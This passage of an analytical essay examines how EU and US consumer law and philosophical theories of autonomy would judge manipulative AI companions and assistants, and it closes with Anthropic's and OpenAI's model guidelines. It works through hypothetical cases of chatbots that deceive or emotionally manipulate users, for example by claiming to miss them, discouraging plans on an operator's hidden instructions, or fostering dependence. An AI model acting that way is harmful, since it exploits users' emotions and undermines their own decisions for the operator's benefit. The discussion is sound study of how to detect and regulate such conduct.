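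The average-consumer test holds consumers to a standard of how carefully they should choose. It assumes someone "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", which many real consumers are not. The standard resembles the idealized preferences that philosophers use, but an ideal adviser such as Lonnie-Plus keeps Lonnie's tastes and circumstances, whereas the average consumer need not share those of the person who complains. Someone who fell for a sales message may get no protection if the average consumer would have seen through it.

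In *Compass Banca* (C-646/22), decided in November 2024, an Italian court asked the Court of Justice whether the average consumer under this standard is perfectly rational or has limited rationality. An Italian lender had offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance policies. Italy's competition authority objected that customers might think they needed the insurance to get the loan, and wanted seven days between the two signatures.

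The Court kept the usual definition, but held that it allows for the possibility that constraints such as cognitive biases impair a person's decisions. It also held that offering the two products together was not automatically unfair. An authority must show that the practice, in its actual circumstances, could materially distort the behaviour of a reasonably careful person. If the authority shows this, it may in principle require a cooling-off period.

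This partly answers Sugden's complaint about nudges. An authority has to connect a bias to something the trader did, and can't infer from the psychological literature alone that customers chose wrongly. The remedy the authority wanted also left the decision with the customers, who could still buy the insurance a week later.

### Is everyone vulnerable online?

The directive makes an exception to the average-consumer standard for practices likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group who are particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". If the trader could reasonably foresee this, an authority judges the practice by its effect on the average member of that group. For example, a company might tell widows that its chatbot can pass on messages from their dead husbands. The average consumer would not believe this, but some recently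 bereaved people might pay.

Many consumer lawyers think this exception is too narrow for digital markets. In the policy brief *Digital Fairness Act*, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that companies whose revenue depends on engagement have an incentive to use manipulative and addictive designs, and that "structural asymmetries of power and information" make those designs possible. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) adds that vulnerability online depends on the situation. Money trouble, exhaustion, distress or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure, and companies can infer these states from people's behaviour and adapt to them.

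The experiments on AI persuasion support part of this argument. Salvi and colleagues' participants were ordinary readers, and a chatbot could still steer most of them to a sponsored book. There is less evidence that companies gain power by knowing each person's weaknesses. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, tailoring political arguments to the individual made them only slightly more persuasive. But arguments about policy are a poor guide to what works on someone who is grieving or short of money, so this result counts against only the strongest claims about tailoring.

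If everyone is vulnerable, an authority can't use the category to decide whom to protect. The argument then supports stricter rules on what companies may do to anyone. Those rules would avoid labelling people, but they would also apply to adults who don't want the protection.

### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the directive. According to the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal keeps the substance of the old law. The memorandum names risks to people's "mental and physical wellbeing" as well as to their economic interests. The proposal is not yet law. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions. The rules would apply 12 months after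 entry into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases.

The proposal changes who counts as vulnerable. It replaces "infirmity" with "disability", keeps age and credulity, and adds "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances and not only from belonging to a category. The threshold is high, however. A man whose wife died last month probably meets it, but a man who has been lonely for years may not, unless somebody can show that loneliness impairs his judgement.

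Other provisions don't depend on whether a consumer is vulnerable. Article 10 would forbid all traders from running an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", and an annex would ban ten tricks in all circumstances, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. An authority that caught a company using one of these tricks wouldn't have to prove that anybody was worse off, because the legislature would already have made that judgement for everyone.

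Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and rewards for daily use. It also covers some AI interactions, which a press report on the draft, 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), describes as AI systems using a simulated relationship to prolong an interaction. The proposal would also make explicit that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, so a practice can be unfair even if it takes only a user's time.

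For the most part, companies would have to provide an off switch for these features. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission considered turning them off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Among people who answered its consultation and supported EU action on addictive design, 58 per cent preferred an opt-in. That group isn't representative of users, but the figure suggests that many of them don't think an off switch is enough.

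Either default would leave users free to choose but would influence their choice, as with Mary's health plan. The Commission's estimate of the benefits involves a similar value judgement. It estimates that the proposed measures would prevent €13.7 billion of consumer detriment a year, including the value of lost time. An hour of scrolling is a loss to a user who meant to go to bed but may be a pleasure to one who didn't, so any such estimate depends on how the economists told the two apart.

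ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, calls "addictive design" a made-up category. Its head of European technology policy says that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, and that defining addictive features by "compulsive" or "excessive" use raises the question whether books and television are addictive too. The objection to "excessive" is a good one, because the word is meaningless without a standard for how much use is right. But legislators don't need a clinical diagnosis to object to a design that keeps people online longer than they want. They could measure excess against the time the user intended to spend, much as Carroll and colleagues proposed for Facebook.

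### Children and emotional dependence

Two months earlier, on 17 September 2026, the Commission had proposed stricter rules for children in the EU KIDS Act. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that companion apps and general chatbots accessible to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".

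The proposal aims to prevent dependence even if the child is happy with it. That is openly paternalistic, but most people accept more paternalism towards children. The rule is hard to apply. A companion chatbot might remember that a child was lonely yesterday, say it missed her and promise always to be there. Each message looks harmless, but over months the child may come to rely on the chatbot instead of other people. Roeingh observes that comfort is also what makes a companion useful, and that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

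The proposal would also stop these chatbots, by default, from using what a minor told them in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Without that exception, a chatbot could miss a warning sign from a child who had mentioned suicidal thoughts the day before. For other information, the rule is based on the assumption that the risk of dependence outweighs the value of talking to a chatbot that can recall personal details, such as a favourite song.

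### The American unfairness test

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a business practice as unfair if it meets three conditions that Congress wrote into the FTC Act in 1994. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. Consumers must not be reasonably able to avoid the injury themselves, and the practice's benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh the injury.

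The FTC had set out most of this in a 1980 policy statement, which says that substantial injury usually means a loss of money or an unwarranted risk to health or safety. A small loss can be enough if it affects many people. Emotional harm and other "more subjective" harms will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The statement says avoidability matters because the FTC brings these cases "not to second-guess the wisdom of particular consumer decisions", but to stop sellers from creating or exploiting obstacles to free choice.

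The FTC does not intervene when consumers could have protected themselves, even if the outcome is bad for them. This rule defers to users' choices more than anything in the AI Act does. The FTC defers to them less when it weighs benefits against harms, because it adds up gains and losses across all consumers. A feature that badly harms a few users could pass if it helps enough others, which is the kind of trade-off Richens and colleagues wanted their separate measure of harm to expose.

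In deception cases, the FTC looks for a misleading claim or omission likely to affect the decisions of people acting reasonably. It needn't prove a separate injury. If a company aims a claim at a particular group, such as older people or the seriously ill, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

### State laws and the first cases

New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, covers adults as well as children. Operators must tell users at the start of an interaction that they are not talking to a human, and remind them at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Operators must also have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to crisis services.

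California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, likewise requires a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. Operators must disclose that a companion chatbot is an AI only if a reasonable person might think it was human. Users they know to be minors get more protection, including a default reminder every three hours to take a break. An early version of the bill would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging people to use a companion more. Legislators removed that requirement, and so avoided deciding how much use is excessive.

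Both states' laws address harms that hardly anyone would dispute, such as suicide and being deceived about whether one is talking to a person. Neither requires an adult to spend less time with a companion chatbot or more time with friends. California also lets people sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation if the violation caused them "injury in fact", but judges will have to work out what that injury might be for a chatbot user.

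The best-known early chatbot cases did not require courts to decide what counts as harm. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had talked to its chatbots intensively, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead, including claims that the app's design was defective. The defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle before trial. The parties disagreed about responsibility and free speech, but not about whether the boy's death was a harm.

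In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind the chatbot Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million for breaching data protection law, including by having no valid legal basis for using people's data and no effective age checks. The authority therefore did not have to show that the chatbot had left any user worse off. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information on how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers.

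### Walter's case

Walter, the widower who gave up the choir for his companion chatbot, is a harder legal case than a bereaved parent or a child because he is an adult and is content. In this example, he pays a monthly subscription, and the company designed the chatbot to discourage plans that compete with it. He would have gone to the choir if the chatbot hadn't said it would miss him. He sleeps well and is no lonelier or more depressed than before. The results below are predictions, and a court might disagree with some of them.

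| Rule | Main obstacle to a case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No serious damage to his health or finances | No violation |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | The same, and loneliness is not a listed vulnerability | No violation |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Whether a careful consumer would have been influenced | Open |
| Proposed Digital Fairness Act | Whether the chatbot's messages count as a manipulative interface | Possible violation |
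| FTC unfairness test | No substantial injury, and he could have closed the app | No violation |
| FTC deception rule | Whether "I'll miss you" misleads a reasonable user | Open |
| New York law | None, if the company sends the notices | No violation |

Under the AI Act, Walter's lawyers could probably show a manipulative technique and a changed decision, but they would also have to show significant harm. The two friends he never made are a loss by some standards, but he doesn't know about them, and there is no medical or financial evidence of the loss. If he stopped eating properly or spent his savings on the app, the result could change even if the chatbot had said the same things to him.

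He has a better chance under consumer law, which doesn't require him to be worse off. Spending another evening on the app is a decision about a product under the interpretation that the Digital Fairness Act would write into law, although declining the choir is not. A company might answer that a reasonably circumspect adult knows a program can't miss anyone. His lawyers could reply that the message worked on him anyway, and that an authority should consider how it affects older people who live alone. Evidence would have to settle whether age makes such people particularly vulnerable to this practice, and many of them would resent the suggestion that it does.

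The FTC would have to treat Walter's contentment as a benefit, and the rest of the unfairness test also favors the company. He could cancel at any time, though a lawyer could argue that the chatbot's emotional appeals made its influence hard to avoid. But avoidability matters only if there is a substantial injury, and a modest subscription that he is glad to pay for is unlikely to count as one. Many similar subscriptions could together amount to a substantial injury, but only if customers would not have paid without the emotional appeals.

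Most of these rules therefore don't interfere with Walter. They override his own view mainly in extreme cases. If he told the chatbot that he wanted to die, New York and California would require a referral to a crisis service even if he didn't want one. New York would also require the app to remind him that it isn't human, even if he already knew. This reminder is a mild form of soft paternalism, because he can read it and carry on.

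### Stigma and choice

One complaint about the categories of vulnerability is that they are insulting. To get the directive's special protection, Walter would have to belong to a group that the law describes as infirm, old or credulous. Some of the companion users whom Eom and colleagues interviewed complained similarly about safety features. The other complaint is that some members of a category aren't vulnerable. Many 80-year-olds handle money better than younger people do, and a company that treated all 80-year-olds as easily fooled might hide options that they wanted.

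Defenders reply that the rules protect choice. In *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*, Kitson (2026) quotes Agustin Reyna of the European Consumer Organisation, who said that consumers need the Digital Fairness Act to regain control of their time and spending online. On this view, a ban on fake notifications restricts the company but not the user, who can still use the app as much as he likes.

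The reply is convincing for tricks like fake notifications, which presumably nobody wants. It is less convincing for features that some people knowingly enjoy. A user may understand that his chatbot has no feelings and still like hearing that it missed him. A rule that banned the phrase would take away something he values, even if the rule were described as a restriction on the company. An off switch, or a default he could change, would let him keep it.

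Personal circumstances are a better basis for protection than fixed categories, because someone can be vulnerable in the month after a funeral without being labelled vulnerable for life. But a company has to know about these circumstances to respond to them, and the more closely it watches for grief or loneliness, the more easily it can exploit them. The Digital Fairness Act's rules on personalised advertising and prices avoid giving companies an excuse for this monitoring. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, traders would not have to process extra personal data to find out who is vulnerable, and the ban on harmful personalised pricing would apply only if they knew "with reasonable certainty". A company could therefore avoid that ban by not finding out which consumers are vulnerable.

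Rules that apply to everyone avoid both labelling users as vulnerable and monitoring them to find out who is. A ban on lying about a chatbot's feelings would protect Walter in the month after the funeral and afterwards, without anyone having to decide whether he was vulnerable. But the ban would have to distinguish a lie from a pretence he had asked for.

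## Whether autonomy-based criteria avoid paternalism

A regulator could enforce a ban on lying about a chatbot's feelings without deciding whether Walter would be better off in the choir, because the ban concerns how the chatbot influences him. Many philosophers would judge all manipulation this way. They leave outcome harm out of the definition and look for process harm, which they often explain as damage to autonomy, a person's ability to make her own decisions and shape her own life. If this approach works, researchers can test for manipulation without a standard for what is in a user's interests.

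### Three definitions based on process

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, in which a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her. The weaknesses include biases that most people share and an individual's own moods and fears. Susser and colleagues would object, for example, to a psychiatrist's advertisement that appears only to people who seem depressed, at the times of day when they probably feel worst.

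The philosopher Robert Noggle instead defines manipulation by the state of mind a manipulator tries to produce. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), he argued that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. On his view, to manipulate someone is to try to make them fall short of these ideals, as when a guilt trip makes a person feel guiltier than she should. Barnhill's definition uses the same idea but adds a condition about self-interest. Noggle's later version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also covers pressure such as nagging, on the theory that it gets people to act against their own better judgement.

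In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) treats indifference as the mark of manipulation. A manipulator chooses a method because it works, and not out of any aim to show the person reasons. No one has to intend a trick. A website owner who lets software test several page designs and keep whichever sells most might end up with a manipulative one without ever looking at it. To detect indifference, Klenk suggests comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced if the aim had been to show this user the reasons.

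All three definitions apply to Dana's conversation, in the version where the company told the chatbot to discourage subscribers from moving abroad:

| Definition | What an evaluator must find out | What an evaluator must judge | Was it manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | What the company intended, what Dana knew, and what the chatbot relied on | Whether her fear of loneliness is a weakness | Probably |
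| Faulty state of mind | Which beliefs and feelings the chatbot was trying to produce | How much fear a lonely winter deserves | Depends on that judgement |
| Indifference | Why the chatbot chose those messages | What counts as a reason for someone in her position | Yes, if it chose them only to keep a subscriber |

An evaluator could reach these verdicts on the evening of the conversation and wouldn't have to change them if she became happier or sadder during her year at home.

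### The case for leaving welfare out

Susser and colleagues argue that the basic harm of manipulation is to how people decide, so even well-meant manipulation harms them. They imagine someone who has struggled with a bad habit all his life and one day finds it gone. He would be glad, but he might also be confused and suspicious about what had happened to him. They also quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even though a decorator might choose better.

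A chatbot that got Walter into the choir by making him feel guilty would also fail a process-based test, even if he made friends there. The philosopher Massimo Renzo, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects to this sort of help. Manipulating someone towards a goal he already has still imposes an end on him, that of reaching the goal, and doesn't treat him as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. On this view, a process-based test can protect against paternalism.

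An autonomy-based test also treats Helen and Martin alike, since a chatbot secretly tried to influence both. It leaves people free to choose badly. Sunstein, in *Manipulation* (2025), mentions the idea that people may have a right to err and to direct their own lives, and thinks it bears on why manipulation is wrong. Dana exercises that right if a chatbot gives her an honest account of both countries and she picks the one that makes her miserable.

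Perhaps the best argument that autonomy-based criteria avoid paternalism is that a process rule restrains the influencer without restricting the user. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, imagines a version of *Othello* in which Desdemona really has been unfaithful. Othello's belief is then true, but he can still complain about how Iago led him to it. Klenk concludes that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice, such as the violation of a right, explains it. An evaluator who accepts this needs a view of what people owe one another, which is itself controversial, but not a view of what would be good for Othello.

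Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, extends the argument to AI agents that help people run their lives. Without such help, people may find modern life too complicated to manage, but if they accept it they may end up living by priorities that the system's designers chose, which the paper calls "autocomplete for life". Koralus thinks that well-meant nudges become much more dangerous when AI systems apply them everywhere, because people stop learning from their own and each other's experiments. Koralus proposes an agent that instead asks Socratic questions to help users reach their own judgements.

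### Deciding what counts as a fault

Words like "weakness" and "faulty" are hard to apply here because an evaluator can often check whether a belief is false but has no similar way to check how frightened Dana should be of a lonely winter. A friend who puts security first would say that her fear was sensible and that she had been ignoring it, while one who puts adventure first would say that the chatbot made her too afraid. They would also disagree about whether she paid too much attention to loneliness and too little to her career. Under Noggle's definition, then, the friends can end up disagreeing about her emotions for the same reasons they disagreed about what was good for her.

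Noggle's original account judges influence by the influencer's own standards, so the evaluator does not impose any. On this account, Iago manipulates Othello because Iago himself thinks the jealousy is unfounded. But a zealot who sincerely believes that everyone should be terrified of leaving home could frighten people without manipulating them. Other philosophers use an objective standard for when a mental state is faulty, which counts the zealot as manipulative but makes the evaluator responsible for the standard.

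Relying on the influencer's standards is especially hard when the influencer is an algorithm. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, imagines a woman, Alice, whose social media feed shows her friends' party photos until she feels dissatisfied with her evenings at home. She then sees an advertisement for concert tickets and buys two. An algorithm had learned that this sequence works on people like her. Graff doubts that anyone can safely say whose intention this was, because philosophers dispute whether companies or algorithms have intentions, and perhaps no employee foresaw the result. Graff therefore drops the requirement of intention and objects to influence that predictably puts people's autonomy at risk when the influencer could have refrained.

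Graff acknowledges that without an intention requirement, an evaluator needs a more substantive account of which influences are acceptable. Alice's dissatisfaction, for example, may have been a passing mood that the feed created or a fair warning that she was spending too many evenings alone, and the click data fit both explanations.

Susser and colleagues face a similar difficulty when they separate nudges that exploit weaknesses from nudges that correct them. They accept nutrition labels, which give people information to reflect on, but think that placing healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulative. Yet a label that lists calories but not flavour also directs attention towards health and away from taste. It is easier to see the label as a correction if one already thinks people give health too little weight.

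Klenk's comparison requires a list of the reasons an honest chatbot would have shown Dana, and Klenk admits that the ideal a manipulator disregards still needs fuller specification. An evaluator could list only the considerations Dana has mentioned herself. That would keep other people's priorities out, but a good adviser sometimes points out something a person hasn't thought of. If the evaluator adds her pension or her ageing parents, somebody has to decide that they belong on the list.

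Evaluators may also infer manipulation from a choice they dislike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a complaint by Sarah Skwire about *Phishing for Phools*, a book on manipulative marketing by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller. Skwire suggests that they saw manipulation where consumers had merely made choices that looked irrational to them, and accuses them of contempt for people poorer than themselves. Whether or not that is fair to the book, an evaluator who can't imagine preferring a chatbot to a choir may make this mistake about Walter and decide that his reasoning must be faulty.

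### When a value is a person's own

Some philosophers define autonomy as acting on desires and values that are really one's own. Their theories differ in how much they require, as shown by a case Graff takes from the philosopher Thomas Hill, in which a wife willingly puts her husband's wishes ahead of her own because she was raised to.

In Harry Frankfurt's theory, a desire is a person's own if it accords with her higher-order desires, which are much like meta-preferences. If the wife wants to be the sort of person who defers, her deference is her own. In John Christman's theory, autonomy also depends on how her desires formed. She must have been able to evaluate her motives in light of her other beliefs and desires, and to change them if she found them wanting. Indoctrination would prevent this, but a woman who considered other ways of living and chose deference could be autonomous.

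Substantive theories also restrict what a person can value or choose and still be autonomous. Graff names Paul Benson and Natalie Stoljar as defenders of such restrictions. In Graff's example, a decision to sell oneself into slavery would not count as autonomous, however carefully someone had made it. A related requirement is self-regard, which means the wife would have to see her own interests as worth considering alongside her husband's.

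| Theory | What an evaluator checks | Is the wife autonomous? | Values the evaluator brings in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Whether she wants to have the desires she acts on | Yes | Inner agreement |
| Christman | How she came to have them, and whether she could revise them | Depends on her history | A view of adequate reflection |
| Substantive | Whether their content, or her view of herself, is acceptable | Probably not | Self-respect, and perhaps equality |

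The fewer of their own standards evaluators apply, the more manipulation they miss. Under Frankfurt's theory, Bob's assistant would no longer count as manipulative once Bob wanted to be a conspiracy theorist. Examining his history helps, but Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, point out that this inquiry has no natural end. If Bob endorses a belief, one can ask how he came to endorse it, then how he acquired the values behind that endorsement, and so on. An evaluator has to stop somewhere, because hardly anybody could pass the test if it went back to childhood.

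Graff's theory requires that an autonomous person be able to act for good reasons and that her decisions cohere well enough with her commitments and plans. Graff leaves open whether good reasons depend on what the person would want after careful deliberation or hold regardless of what she wants. An argument that social media puts autonomy at risk can leave this open, but anyone judging Dana's transcript would have to choose between the two views. The coherence requirement is modest, since Graff allows people to have varied commitments and to change them. Someone who happily drifts from one pursuit to the next might still fail it, and might not see that as a fault.

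### "Authentic values" in the Claude study

*Who's in Charge?*, the disempowerment study of Claude, depends on such a theory because it classes a person as disempowered if her value judgements are "inauthentic". It takes no position on what she should value. In its forest example, pressure to put economic needs above nature would count just as much as pressure to do the reverse.

The researchers take a side on how people should come by their values. They write that each person must discover her own, and cite the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who tried to restore his clients' ability to sense what mattered to them and act on it. Many therapists and secular readers will find this obvious, but a devout person may think that she received her values from scripture or a teacher, and that trusting her inner sense of what matters leads people astray.

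Suppose such a woman asks Claude every week what her religion requires of her and does what it says. Under Frankfurt's theory, her judgements are authentic if she wants to be guided in this way. Christman would want to know how she came to rely on Claude. A substantive theorist might object to complete deference however it began. The researchers' definition doesn't settle which of these tests to use.

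In practice, the researchers rated how far users handed their moral judgements over to the AI, so the devout woman could get a high rating while acting on her deepest convictions. A high rating is a reasonable warning sign of potential distortion, but it would become paternalistic for a developer to treat it as a harm and train Claude to stop answering her.

To find actual distortion, the researchers relied partly on users' expressions of regret. This method depends very little on the researchers' values, but it misses users who are content with what the AI did to them.

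### Raising the bar for a voluntary choice

Joel Feinberg's soft paternalism, which lets voluntary choices stand, has a similar weakness. In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg described a perfectly voluntary choice as one made by a competent, well-informed adult who is not being pressured or manipulated and whose judgment is not distorted by a state such as exhaustion or strong emotion. Few real choices meet all these conditions, so he required only that a choice be voluntary enough, with a higher standard for choices that are riskier or harder to reverse.

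Much then depends on where an evaluator sets the threshold. Suppose there are six conditions, and a typical choice has an 80 per cent chance of meeting each, independently of the others. If a choice must meet at least four to count as voluntary, about 90 per cent of choices do. If it must meet at least five, about 66 per cent do, and if it must meet all six, only 26 per cent do. By raising the threshold from four to six, an evaluator could go from overriding one choice in ten to overriding about three in four, and still claim to interfere only with choices that weren't really the person's own.

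Autonomy comes in degrees, so evaluators of AI influence can set a stricter standard for decisions they dislike. Suppose Dana decided to move abroad, then changed her mind and stayed. When she decided to stay, she was tired and upset, and she didn't know what life abroad would be like. But she may have been just as tired when she decided to leave, and she knew no more about the other country then. An evaluator who dislikes the decision to stay will be tempted to apply the stricter standard only to that decision.

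Feinberg's sliding scale sensibly requires riskier choices to be more fully voluntary, since signing away a house deserves more scrutiny than ordering lunch. But an evaluator can't judge which of two choices is riskier without knowing what would count as a loss. If someone must choose between an adventurous job and a partner who offers security, the riskier choice depends on whether they value adventure or security more. Researchers could limit the problem by deciding in advance how voluntary a choice must be at each level of risk, and applying that standard equally to decisions they like and decisions they don't.

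### Buss's objection

Autonomy-based criteria assume that manipulation damages autonomy, which the philosopher Sarah Buss denied in 2005. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buss argues that a manipulator doesn't take away a person's ability to choose, and usually counts on her making a choice. Buss also denies that an autonomous person would always reject such influence. People falling in love hide their faults and play hard to get, and few of them would want a courtship without such behavior.

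Defenders of the link between manipulation and loss of autonomy can reply that false beliefs make it harder for a person to achieve aims she has chosen for herself, which is a loss of autonomy in one ordinary sense. This reply is convincing in the case of Dana, who didn't know whose aims the chatbot was serving. It is less convincing for open flattery or nagging, where the person knows what is happening. If Buss is right about those cases, an evaluator who finds no loss of autonomy may still object on other grounds, such as dishonesty or disrespect.

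In an example from Klenk and Hancock, Cordula uses an app called Breakthrough, which reminds her of her goals, shows her where social convention may have shaped them, and prompts her to reconsider them. She drops several old friends, trains for a triathlon, and fully endorses her new life. Klenk and Hancock think that she is autonomous but also seems manipulated, because the app has such an overpowering influence on her. The example will not persuade everyone, because the app appears to be open about what it does and so doesn't manipulate her under the hidden-influence definition. People who feel uneasy about Cordula may simply think that she should have kept her friends.

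Cordula's case also raises a doubt about the Socratic agent that Koralus recommends, because an agent that only asks questions still has to choose which ones to ask. "Are you seeing these friends out of habit?" and "Who would you call in a crisis?" are both fair questions for her, but they would probably lead her in different directions.

### Users who ask for manipulation

Suppose a smoker tells her chatbot to make her feel guilty whenever she mentions cigarettes, using whatever works and without announcing what it is doing. The chatbot complies, picking its messages purely for their effect. Klenk's definition seems to count this as manipulation, and so does Noggle's if the guilt is excessive. It is unclear whether the hidden-influence definition does, because she knows about the arrangement but may not recognise a particular message as part of it.

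If an evaluator fails the chatbot anyway to protect Priya's reasoning, the test keeps her from getting help she chose. This is still paternalism, though it concerns how she thinks rather than her welfare. If the evaluator passes the chatbot because she consented, somebody has to decide whether her consent was informed and voluntary enough, which brings back Feinberg's threshold. Klenk mentions people who willingly adopt manipulative health assistants but leaves the question open.

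Consent like Priya's should usually count because she named the goal and the method, and presumably she can call it off. A line in the terms of service about "personalised encouragement" would be much weaker, and consenting to be made to feel guilty about smoking doesn't cover a company's secret plan to sell her nicotine gum. It is harder to judge the cases where Claude users called it "Master" or "guru" and asked it to "command" or "discipline" them. A few may have been enjoying a game and others may have been in serious trouble, so a rule that treated them all the same would misjudge some of them.

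### Which criteria bring in the least

A test for concealment depends least on anyone's view of a good life, if it leaves out the part about weaknesses. An evaluator must determine whether the chatbot said anything false, whether the operator had a goal that the user didn't know about, and whether knowing about it would have mattered to her. The user can answer the last question herself. The test still assumes that honesty is valuable, but people with very different aims can accept that.

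Klenk's indifference criterion is the next best at avoiding paternalism, at least when the evaluator can see the chatbot's instructions or training and uses reasons that the user recognises. It also covers cases that a test for concealment misses, such as Klenk's examples of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, which buyers may see through, and subscriptions that are exhausting to cancel. Counting emotional appeals in transcripts can't replace finding out why the system made them, and in Google DeepMind's policy experiments such counts did little to predict who changed their minds.

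Judging whether emotions are faulty requires considerably more value judgment from the evaluator, except in clear cases such as panic over an invented danger. Christman's theory has a similar problem because it requires a standard of adequate reflection. Substantive theories of autonomy require the most value judgment. They may be right that the deferential wife lacks autonomy, but an evaluator who uses one is judging the wife's values and should say so.

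Even the least demanding criteria only identify manipulation and don't determine when to allow it. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulating someone could be justified if it were the only way to save her life. That case is easy to judge, but when less is at stake, somebody has to weigh the damage to a person's decision-making against the benefit to her, and measuring the benefit requires a standard of interests. A flat ban would avoid the weighing but would forbid some manipulation that nearly everyone would welcome.

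Process-based criteria also miss harm from open and honest influence. Suppose Omar, 58, asks a chatbot for the strongest case for putting his pension into his brother's restaurant. The chatbot tells him it will argue one side because he asked, gives accurate figures, and mentions how often new restaurants fail. The case persuades him to invest. Two years later, the restaurant has closed and he has to sell his house. The chatbot hid nothing, caused no false belief, and chose its arguments to show him the reasons he had asked for.

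Calling this manipulation would be a mistake. But if thousands of people lost their savings after conversations like Omar's, a developer who tested only for manipulation would not detect the losses. Measuring them separately again requires a standard of users' interests, but a modest one is enough, since Omar could have said before the conversation that he wanted to keep his house.

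## Who sets the standard: developers, users or negotiated rules

Even if Omar had set the standard for his own case, someone else would have decided whether the chatbot asked him what he wanted and how it used his answer. At present, the company that builds the model mostly makes those decisions. Alternatively, each user could choose, or the people affected could agree on how an assistant should treat its users.

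| | Developers decide | Users decide | Negotiated rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the last word | The company | The user, within limits the company sets | The people who take part in the negotiation |
| How a user can contest a decision | Complain, change a setting or leave | Override the model or switch modes | Press for a different rule |
| Users who can't choose well | Depend on the company's safeguards | May never turn on the mode that would help them | Depend on others to speak for them |

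### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic trains Claude partly on what it calls a constitution, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from the model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five things for Claude to weigh when it helps a user: her request, the goal behind it, her unstated preferences, her right to decide about her own life, and her wellbeing. If she wants a bug in her code fixed in a way that seems wrong to Claude, it should raise the problem and then do it her way.

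Under the item on wellbeing, Claude should consider a user's "long-term flourishing" as well as her immediate interests, "without being paternalistic or dishonest". Relying on Claude is acceptable if she would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but a lesson may serve her better if she has said she wants to improve. If she relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it and also show that it cares about her having other sources of support.

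Anthropic is therefore using several standards at once. A user's requests and goals are stated preferences, the rule about reliance appeals to an idealized preference, and the concern that the user should have other support comes close to an objective list. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to treat people as intelligent adults "who are capable of determining what is good for them". If users determine that, it isn't clear what "flourishing" adds to their own account. If it does add something, Claude needs another idea of a good life, and people who have thought hard about the question still disagree about cases such as whether a hermit can live one.

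Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules, because rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. They worry that a rule to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations could teach the model to care more about covering itself than about the person. They accept that judgement is harder to predict and evaluate. It is also harder to contest. Walter could show that a chatbot had broken a rule against bringing up the choir twice, but he would struggle to show that it had given his flourishing too much weight.

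OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The latest version, described in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026), has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within what remains. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves", which counts against making users dependent. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says responses should serve the user's benefit, not revenue or time on the site.

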